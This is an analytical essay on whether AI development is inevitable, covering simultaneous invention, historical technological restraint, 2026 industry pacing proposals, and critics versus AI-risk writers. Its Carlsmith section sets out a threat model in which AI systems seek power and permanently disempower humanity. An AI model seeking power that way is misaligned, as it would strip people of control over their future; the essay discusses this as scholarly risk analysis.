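Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this evidence to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the stream but not stop it. They expect AI agents that replace workers to outcompete tools that assist them, since a thousand robots could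 clean a thousand rooms with no person present. They think the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or leave it to others.

There are good examples of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. In February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies.

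They also give an example from AI. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The gap was short, but it shows how quickly one company moved when it was already looking for ways to use more computing power, so it is weak evidence about what would have happened without that company.

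### Chance and necessity

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that chance could produce lists like Merton's. Suppose ten laboratories work separately on a problem, and each has a one in ten chance of solving it before news of a solution makes the others stop. On average, one laboratory succeeds. But the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. The chance that exactly one succeeds is 39 percent, and the chance that two or more do is 26 percent. With many more laboratories, each with a smaller chance, the figures approach the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k successes is

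P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Here μ is the average number of successes for each possible discovery, and e is about 2.718. The results depend heavily on μ:

| Average successes (μ) | Nobody succeeds | One success | Two or more | Multiples as a share of all discoveries that people make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

When μ is 1, multiples are very common, and yet people miss more than a third of the possible discoveries in the period.

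The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had pointed out in 1963 that Merton's data roughly fit this distribution. Of Merton's 264 multiples, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four and 17 had more. For 1,000 possible discoveries and a μ of 1, the formula predicts 184, 61, 15 and 4. If ripe discoveries were almost certain, as with a μ of 5, groups of four or five discoverers would be the most common, but pairs are by far the most common in Merton's list.

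The fit doesn't prove that people miss a third of possible discoveries, because nobody can count the ones they missed. Simonton's model also gives every discovery the same chance, but a similar list could result if some were nearly certain and others very unlikely. Merton's 17 large groups, where the formula predicts 4, suggest that some discoveries were much more likely than others.

A multiple does show redundancy among inventors. If Bell had died in 1875, Gray would probably have produced a telephone. But that doesn't mean someone had to produce one, just as two winning lottery tickets don't show that somebody had to win. Bell and Gray also depended on the same demand, since both came to the telephone while looking for a way to send several telegraph messages along one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted. Gray's work therefore didn't make the invention any less dependent on the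 telegraph industry.

If one AI company closed, its rivals would soon build what it had planned. But most of the leading developers use chips made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, and raise money from the same pool of investors, so a shock to either could delay all of them at once.

### How often discoveries coincide

Because Merton and his predecessors collected only multiples, their lists can't show how common multiples are. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that estimate the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average project was half finished, that implies about 2.5 percent per project. Biologists deposit protein structures in a shared database before they publish, and these records show that 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017 had two teams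 working on them at the same time. American patent disputes suggest a far lower rate, about 0.02 percent.

In Simonton's model, a rate of 3 percent corresponds to a μ of about 0.06. Taken literally, this means that people miss about sixteen equally accessible discoveries for every one they make. New Things Under the Sun makes a similar calculation over time. If a researcher abandons an idea and the chance of someone else publishing it is 2 or 3 percent a year, the idea will more likely than not still be unpublished after 20 years.

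Important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered because they attract more people. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the chance of rediscovery is 10 percent a year, the chance that an idea stays undiscovered for 20 years falls to 12 percent. New Things Under the Sun concludes that the main trunk of science and technology would survive the loss of almost any researcher, but that the branches and twigs would not. Even large branches can differ when communities are separated. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when the Cold War ended and he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such questions.

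The ideas most at risk of delay are those whose importance is recognized only later. Neural networks were one of these for much of their history. Few researchers worked on them in the 1990s and 2000s, so losing a handful of people or grants might have delayed deep learning by years. Now that governments and investors regard AI as important, losing a few researchers would matter much less. The claim that someone will build more capable AI therefore gets much stronger support from the evidence on simultaneous invention today than it would have in 2005.

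### Replies to Mechanize

In *Technocalvinism* (2025), Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, compares the Mechanize view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already chosen who will be saved. He objects that the Aztecs are a poor example of convergence, because they put wheels on toys but never used wheels for transport. The usual explanation is that Mexico had no animals that could pull a cart, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas loaded llamas but never harnessed them.

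This is a good objection to the idea that societies facing the same problem always reach the same solution. Of the four claims about AI, though, it counts against the claim that adoption is inevitable, not the claim that invention is, since the Aztecs had the wheel. Another of his examples is more relevant to invention. Greek craftsmen built a geared device that predicted the movements of the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. A capability can vanish for well over a thousand years if only a few workshops have it.

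Drago's main example of steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar power from when they were too expensive to compete until they became cheap. This is strong evidence that people can change the order in which technologies mature. But nobody had to give anything up, and countries kept burning coal while they added solar panels. Persuading every developer to forgo a profitable kind of AI would be harder than subsidising a safer kind.

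Drago also calls the Mechanize argument unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues say that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. If people don't build a technology, a defender can say that its advantages weren't overwhelming. The charge is fair as long as the advantages are judged after the outcome is known. To test the claim, a historian would have to find technologies that generals or investors at the time expected to be decisive, and then count how many were built.

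His complaint that Mechanize recruits engineers for a future it considers inevitable is weaker, because someone can believe automation is inevitable and still want to hasten it. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay automation or bring it forward, and they want it sooner because they expect it to cure diseases and create abundance.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, grants that water tends to run downhill but points out that some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Its best example is the British Empire, which was probably bound to break up. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India the end of British rule displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. All three became independent, but how it happened mattered enormously to the people who lived through it. The path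 could also matter for AI, even if automation is certain, because a faster transition leaves less time for voters and legislators to prepare.

### Technologies that people chose not to build

Restraint is a deliberate decision to delay or not build a technology that is feasible and tempting. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, surveys examples. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons that would have scattered "death dust". Edward Teller's proposed bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Weather control programmes from the Vietnam era ended after governments agreed to a treaty. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation.

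Maas separates these decisions from delays that nobody intended. People wove cloth for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. Investors in England avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Such cases show that a useful invention can be delayed for a long time, but they provide little guidance to anyone who wants to stop one on purpose.

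In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, uses both kinds of case to argue that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. She notes that Alexander Fleming saw mould killing bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. So caution can hold back even a very valuable technology, sometimes with terrible consequences.

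Grace also argues that if people came to believe a certain kind of AI would destroy the world, including its makers, they would have no more reason to build it than any other useless device. This argument applies only if the makers hold that belief. A company that puts the risk at 5 percent and expects enormous profits if the disaster doesn't happen may go ahead, and the people who decide to build are likely to be the most optimistic.

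### What makes restraint possible

Three conditions seem to affect whether restraint lasts: how much of an advantage the technology gives, how many people or states could build it, and how easily others can detect a violation. Five well-known cases differ on all three.

| Technology | Strategic advantage | Who could build it | Ease of detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Small at first | A few dozen laboratories at first | Low | A pause of months, then safety rules |
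| Human cloning | Small and slow to appear | Many laboratories | Low before a birth | No confirmed birth |
| Blinding lasers | Modest | Several advanced armies | Low before use | A treaty in force since 1998 |
| Supersonic airliners | Small | A few manufacturers with state support | Very high | Passenger service ended in 2003 |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | A few dozen states | Moderate | Nine states have them |

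In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Scientists largely complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety precautions. The American rules that followed in 1976 bound only laboratories with federal funding. In 1978 the young company Genentech announced that it had made human insulin in bacteria, using synthetic DNA that the rules didn't cover. Biologists never tried to give up the technology, but they gained time to study the hazards, and the rules became looser as the fears receded.

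Barnett and colleagues find human cloning the hardest case to explain. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and Chinese scientists reported cloned monkeys in 2018, but no one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Grace finds it remarkable that so many countries have held back without an explicit agreement. Barnett and colleagues reply that a country would wait decades for any benefit from cloning its ablest citizens, and that only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. They are right that this delay makes human cloning a poor guide to technologies that bring immediate benefits. Still, it is an exception to the view that people build everything they can, and the restraint has lasted without inspectors because most people find the idea repugnant and few expect to gain from it.

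Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had deployed them on a large scale. The treaty covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but allows those that dazzle people or damage sensors, so armies kept most military uses of lasers. It has no inspection system. Neither does the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then violated with an enormous secret programme. The outcomes probably differed because governments thought they had less to gain from cheating on the laser ban. States may keep a promise that nobody can check if breaking it would bring little advantage, but they want proof that their rivals are complying if they believe the advantage is large.

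Supersonic airliners are almost impossible to hide because they make a loud boom. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and US regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Britain and France built Concorde anyway and flew passengers on it from 1976 until 2003. High fuel costs hurt Concorde at least as much as objections to its noise did, so the case mixes restraint with commercial failure. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban, and several companies want to build supersonic airliners again.

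Both sides cite nuclear weapons as evidence. Barnett and colleagues treat them as the true test, because nothing else could replace them, and observe that many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop them. According to Verfassungsblog, between 31 and 38 states pursued or considered nuclear weapons, and most of them gave up. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. The two readings address separate claims, since restraint greatly limited the spread of nuclear weapons even though it failed to prevent their invention.

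Outside conditions also helped states abstain from nuclear weapons. American protection gave many of them part of the benefit of having a bomb, and the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programs. Making the explosive material requires large plants, which inspectors and satellites can often find. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all, which it did as its border wars ended and the Soviet threat faded.

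Five cases that differ in so many ways can't show how much each condition matters, but none of them combines a large advantage, many possible builders, poor detection and lasting restraint. Maas thinks AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in other cases. Developers can sell each intermediate model, whereas a nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, would earn nothing until it flew. No single institution owns AI the way a defence ministry might own a weapons programme. The most expensive AI models are still somewhat easier to control than these differences suggest, because only a handful of companies can afford to train them, in data centres that are difficult to hide. Cheaper training methods would make control harder.

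### Losing the ability to build a weapon

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the bomb could be uninvented, which opponents of disarmament often deny. Their argument depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people have but cannot fully write down, such as riding a bicycle. Physics textbooks would survive disarmament, but if the last experienced designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to relearn much of the craft by trial and error.

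The history of the first bombs supports this. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The British also took longer than the Americans, even though British scientists had worked on the original.

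In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article on the same research, Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that the Soviet Union also struggled to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. The delay therefore reflects shortages of both material and skill, and nobody can say how much of it each caused. They also accept that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly. Disarmament might still destroy the ability to build sophisticated weapons. When they interviewed American designers, they found that only a few dozen fully experienced ones remained.

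Later events partly support this argument. In the 2000s, American engineers needed a classified material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish old warheads, but the plant that made it had closed and most of its staff had left. The engineers spent years and tens of millions of dollars learning to make it again, and discovered that the original process had relied on an impurity that nobody had known was important. They eventually succeeded, which fits the more modest version of the argument, that lost skill makes a weapon slow and expensive to rebuild.

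AI would probably be harder to uninvent. Anyone with a copy of a trained model and enough computers can run it without the skill of the people who trained it. Training a better model still takes experience that engineers pass on in person. But that experience is becoming less scarce, because AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies and can help newcomers fill gaps in the written record.

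### Selection effects and the value of delay

Both bodies of evidence are subject to selection bias. Histories of science record successes and leave out possible discoveries that no one made. Verfassungsblog notes a similar bias in the evidence on restraint, since everyone remembers the weapons that arms control failed to stop, but weapons that engineers proposed and officials rejected get little mention. Historians may also assume that officials rejected these weapons because they would not have worked.

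Sometimes that assumption is correct. Maas's list includes Project Westford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. The Air Force put the needles into orbit in 1963 and they worked, but communications satellites soon made them unnecessary. In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" after disappointing results. Neither project shows anyone resisting a strong temptation. A collection of cases of restraint will include many projects that lost to better ones, just as a collection of multiples will include pairs of inventions that resemble each other only loosely.

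A fairer sample would start with what people expected at the time. A historian could take every technology that military planners in 1960 judged feasible and important, and trace what happened to each one. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale, so no one can say what fraction of tempting technologies people have given up.

Restraint can also end. In 1964 the United States cancelled a cruise missile with a nuclear-powered engine, which Maas lists among the weapons the country gave up. In October 2025 Russia announced that its own nuclear-powered missile, the Burevestnik, had flown 14,000 kilometres. Anyone who believes that people eventually build everything would see this as another temporary delay. But the delay lasted about 60 years, which is most of what people worried about the weapon in 1964 could have hoped for.

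The value of a delay is easy to underestimate. Suppose the chance that someone builds a dangerous system is 10 percent each year. The average wait is ten years, and the system has an 88 percent chance of existing within 20 years. If laws and public disapproval cut the annual chance to 2 percent, the average wait grows to 50 years, and the chance within 20 years falls to 33 percent. Somebody eventually builds the system in both cases. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk often treat a temporary delay as worthless.

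How people use a delay matters more than how long it lasts. Biologists used their pause to agree on precautions. A delay in AI would help most if researchers used it to learn how to control more capable systems, and least if developers spent it accumulating chips and then advanced all at once. Delay also does harm, as the strep A vaccines show. *Water Above the Ocean* favours giving society time to prepare but also expects many people to die because of resistance to self-driving cars.

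### Pacing in 2026

During 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported slowing development. The year therefore tested whether people would hold back a technology expected to bring a very large advantage, and there was much less action to slow development than talk about it.

The American government caused the clearest interruption. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026), a June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not regain access until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6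 at the government's request. The analysis describes the result as licensing in practice.

A government can therefore withdraw a finished model, even when the developer is one of the richest companies in the field and the model is already earning money. This counts against the view that commercial pressure always wins. But the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, and taking a model off the market does not in itself stop a company from training the next one. The episode is much better evidence that governments can control release than that they can control development.

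In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complains that politics is slow, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In September he published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. That month, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

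Chatbot subscribers filed the lawsuit on 18 September, alleging that the leaders of the four companies, including Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, were making an illegal agreement between competitors when they publicly supported slowing down. Antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products because such agreements usually harm customers. Whatever the courts decide, the suit shows that some of the pressure to race comes from law, which legislators can change, though they may not want to. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most who answered opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

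China is a harder problem for any American agreement. The best downloadable Chinese models are only months behind the leading American ones. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a close follower has little room for caution unless enmity is low. If the American companies paused for a year on their own, they could lose their lead, so a longer pause would need Chinese participation or a way to slow Chinese developers.

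Talk of slowing down had no visible effect on capability that autumn. In October, after Amodei's essay, METR's assessment put Anthropic's recent progress at about twice its earlier pace. That doesn't show he was insincere, because he and others want companies to act together.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would move over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

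Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested defining a limit in terms of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is the inverse of the average probability that the model gives to the right token. According to the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, Chinchilla's perplexity is about 7.2, a model with 1,000 times the computing power would reach 6.4, and a perfect model would reach 6.2. Developers already calculate perplexity and can predict it from scaling laws, which makes it an attractive measure.

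Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then obey the limit while its models kept improving. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because a state that wants a bomb has to produce uranium or plutonium, and they know how much a bomb requires.

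## What scholars on each side write about inevitability

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Critics of the industry think that its leaders, and many scholars of catastrophic AI risk, write as though knowing how to build a technology obliged people to build it. Some of those scholars do write this way, but others are campaigning for a ban.

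### The case against talk of inevitability

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, describes how such talk might work, a process he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". In his account, executives first announce that AGI will arrive within five to 20 years whether people like it or not. That is soon enough to justify enormous investment now, but far enough away that nobody has to answer for the prediction yet. Investors then put in money, researchers join the laboratories that receive it, and governments hold back from regulating for fear of handicapping their own companies. Research on other kinds of AI loses funds and staff. If AGI does arrive, the prediction will have been partly self-fulfilling.

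O'Sullivan thinks that talking about superhuman AI as inevitable gives companies political power. When an executive warns that AI could end humanity and then offers to build it responsibly, he argues, governments come to feel they need that executive. Politicians who are busy with future AI also have less time for warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm already controls. He sees the assumption of inevitability even in the field's vocabulary, because anyone who makes "alignment" the central problem has already accepted that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical, not political.

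AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, makes the argument about public agency most directly. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that people first treat AGI as a possibility and then as a fixed assumption behind every other policy, when it should be one outcome among several that a government could promote or avoid. Citizens end up debating how to align superintelligence with human values, and stop asking what kinds of AI they want and who should build them. Müller and Spielkamp add that fear of extinction doesn't threaten a company's profits, which are safe if its AI stays under control and no longer matter if everyone dies.

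Showing who gains from a forecast doesn't settle whether it is true. The argument that forecasts serve the forecaster's interests also fits some people far better than others. OpenAI gains if investors believe that AGI is close, but writers who want governments to outlaw the most advanced AI are trying to end OpenAI's main project.

O'Sullivan's best evidence about power is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour, and employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman soon returned, and directors who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company cared about profit, not about saving humanity. But the episode makes the company's course look less open than he suggests. Directors with the legal authority to change its leadership failed to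 do so because staff and investors had too much to lose. This is closer to Allan Dafoe's account of competitive pressure than to the idea that people only have to notice that they are free.

### Which claims the critics attack

Müller and Spielkamp mainly attack the first of the four claims about AI, that someone will build what is possible. One of their examples is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper in which the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the intellectual work done by AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that business can go on as usual only if the trends behind this growth more or less stop. This conditional claim leaves open whether anyone could stop them. The criticism is stronger against the paper's focus on preparation, because readers who concentrate on preparing for an intelligence explosion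 may never ask whether it could be prevented.

Some critics of the first claim worked inside the field. When Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp first published *Democratising Risk* in 2021, Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The 2024 version objects that the field's most influential writers treat dangerous technologies as if they developed independently of politics. It traces this view to Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many effective altruists think that controlling technology is possible but a poor use of effort. In all three cases, researchers rarely study how to stop dangerous technologies.

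Their clearest example is *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk over the next hundred years and accepts that slowing or halting its development could help, but he recommends research into safe AGI rather than a moratorium. This is good evidence that the field neglected restraint, but weaker evidence of determinism, because Ord thinks restraint is possible.

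Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear whether the determinism they see is a description or a recommendation. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, even if people live well for a billion years without it. Someone who accepts that definition has a reason to keep building even if stopping would be easy. Telling them that people can choose whether to build a technology won't change their mind, because they disagree with Cremer and Kemp about what is worth having.

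Cremer and Kemp also use history to argue against the idea that the strongest technology wins. They point out that early in the industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. Factory owners chose steam because they could put the engines in towns, where they could hire plenty of desperate people. This example counts against explaining adoption by engineering merit alone, but it fits Dafoe's theory of competitive pressure, since an owner who finds cheaper labour gains an advantage over rivals.

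Cremer and Kemp ask the field to take bans seriously, but they also warn that governments use fear of catastrophe to justify secrecy, surveillance and emergency powers. These positions are in tension, because a lasting ban on advanced AI would probably require inspectors in data centres and controls on chips. Cremer and Kemp want the public to deliberate about such measures before experts recommend them. That might make a ban more legitimate, but people who expect dangerous AI within a few years may think it would take too long.

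Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, questions whether AI is a single thing that could be inevitable. She argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to one coherent set of technologies. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess or match photographs of faces are separate systems, and selling them under one name makes them all seem more credible because chatbots are fluent. If she is right, the four claims are meaningless unless the speaker names a technology.

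This is a useful demand, and AI risk scholars can meet it by naming a capability, such as doing a company's research without human staff. Bender is less convincing when she describes language models as only manipulating the form of language, since the same general-purpose models now write software, translate and prove theorems. Her history of how developers came to prefer very large models is more convincing. It runs from the speech researcher Robert Mercer's 1980s slogan, "There's no data like more data", through a huge collection of labelled images to the success in 2012 of a large neural network trained on those images. She notes that the idea of a thinking machine does not in itself require vast data centres.

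In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026), a professor of AI and society at King's College London, writes about the adoption of AI and objects that determinism makes change seem inevitable "when it is actually a choice". In her institute's survey of the British public about resistance to AI, 70 percent of respondents felt that avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible. So someone else often makes the choice. A person can ignore an AI summary at the top of a search page, but she has little say over what her employer buys or what comes with her phone.

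Devlin also reports that a feeling of powerlessness is feeding resentment, and that people are suing over copyright, marching against data centres and writing to their MPs in the tens of thousands. Talk of inevitability may provoke resistance as well as resignation, much as Jedlička expects fear of a technological singularity to do. None of these critics tests which effect is stronger, which would require comparing people who have heard such talk with similar people who have not.

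The claim that consequences are fixed gets less attention. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attacks it by questioning the premise that any intelligent actor will inevitably try to dominate. He thinks this premise comes from how natural selection shaped people and other animals. Their evolution is an unreliable guide to software. But Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis does not depend on natural selection, so a critic would have to answer it separately.

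### What AI risk authors say about stopping AI

The clearest statement of the first claim predates the field. In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. But he thought the consequences were not fixed and that people could still influence how the singularity began. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off. Mechanize takes a similar view of full automation but wants to speed up its arrival.

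Eliezer Yudkowsky disagrees with Vinge about the ban. In a March 2023 article in *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also said that states should be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the agreement. Müller and Spielkamp list this article in a footnote as a pessimistic example of technological determinism. That label is hard to defend, because someone who thought a halt was impossible would not ask governments to enforce one.

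Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will almost certainly die, and they want an international treaty to stop anyone from building it. They would make it illegal to keep more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring. So they reject the first claim and come close to accepting the fourth, at least for one way of building AI. They already agree with critics who say that technology is a choice. If their case has a weak point, it is the argument that present methods would almost certainly produce a system that kills people.

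In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter cited human cloning as evidence that society had held back before. A six-month pause assumes only that people can change the timing of AI development, so someone who thought AGI was certain in the long run could have signed. The institute's October 2025 statement went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. This assumes that people could refrain from building superintelligence for as long as those conditions remain unmet, possibly forever.

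All these campaigners accept that competition is powerful, so they appeal to governments or to every laboratory at once. Vinge thought that a ban would fail because someone would always break it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a treaty with inspections could cover everyone who matters. Their disagreement with Vinge is about how well states can enforce an agreement. The record of arms control can help answer that question, unlike general arguments about determinism.

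Someone who believes AI can be stopped can still make it harder to stop. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by interesting people in the subject, helping DeepMind find funding when few took AGI seriously, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, and nobody can check how much difference Yudkowsky made. But the effect Altman described is the kind O'Sullivan writes about, and Yudkowsky was trying to prevent it.

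Many AI risk scholars neither predict that AI will be built nor campaign to stop it, but reason step by step about what would have to happen for it to cause a catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a good example. Carlsmith, a philosopher, divided the danger before 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

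| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that is highly capable and makes and carries out plans | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
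| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities give about 5 percent, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. If the first two steps were certain, the result would be about 10 percent, so most of his uncertainty is about what happens once the incentives exist. If laws reduced the incentives enough to lower the second figure from 80 to 20 percent, the total would fall to about 1.3 percent. An argument like this can be wrong at any step, but it is not determinist, because people could affect the outcome at nearly every step.

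### Dafoe's reply

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, restated the critics' argument that talking about AGI as if it were bound to come deprives citizens of the chance to imagine something else. He replied that reformers need a realistic model of what they can change, because without one they will spend their energy where their efforts meet equal resistance and neglect places where a small effort would have a lasting effect.

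He argues that history is more than the sum of what everyone tries to do. For example, the economies of Germany and Japan returned to their prewar paths surprisingly soon after the Second World War. Something about those societies resisted even an enormous shock, while other systems may amplify a small push. He suggests paying special attention when people are about to invest heavily in new infrastructure, because the money they spend will make it harder to change course later. By that standard, protests against a data centre are well timed if they happen before it is built.

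Dafoe's own career suggests that he thinks individuals matter. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined DeepMind partly because, at pivotal moments, a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room. Critics such as Cremer and Kemp would accept that and ask why so few people get to make these decisions. They might also point out that he works for one of the companies whose AI development they want to control.

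A deeper problem with asking for an accurate picture is that a forecast can cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose that 100 legislators all privately want a treaty on AI, but each will support it in public only if she expects at least 50 of the others to do so. If a respected analyst tells them that the treaty has no chance, none of them will speak up, and if the analyst tells them that it will pass, they will all support it. Either forecast would prove correct. Reformers in this position need to know what would happen if others joined them, and a plain forecast of success or failure can mislead them. Confidence helps much less when the obstacle is a rival state that does not want the treaty and can hide what it builds. Dafoe's advice is sound if the realistic model distinguishes between these two cases, and the critics' advice is sound mainly in cases like that of the legislators.

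### Studies of the texts

Most of these criticisms rest on passages the critic picked out, but a few scholars have read the texts more systematically. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifestos on their visions of the future, their views of social order and values, the role they give to science and technology, and how much control they attribute to people. They used *The Problem*, from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to represent people who fear extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* to represent people who want to speed technology up, and the research philosophy of Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to represent critical scholars of AI.

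Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR are all determinist. In their reading, MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments install an "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen expects prosperity as long as nobody obstructs the market, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist. They think each treats one future as the only possible one, then presents its own programme as the only alternative.

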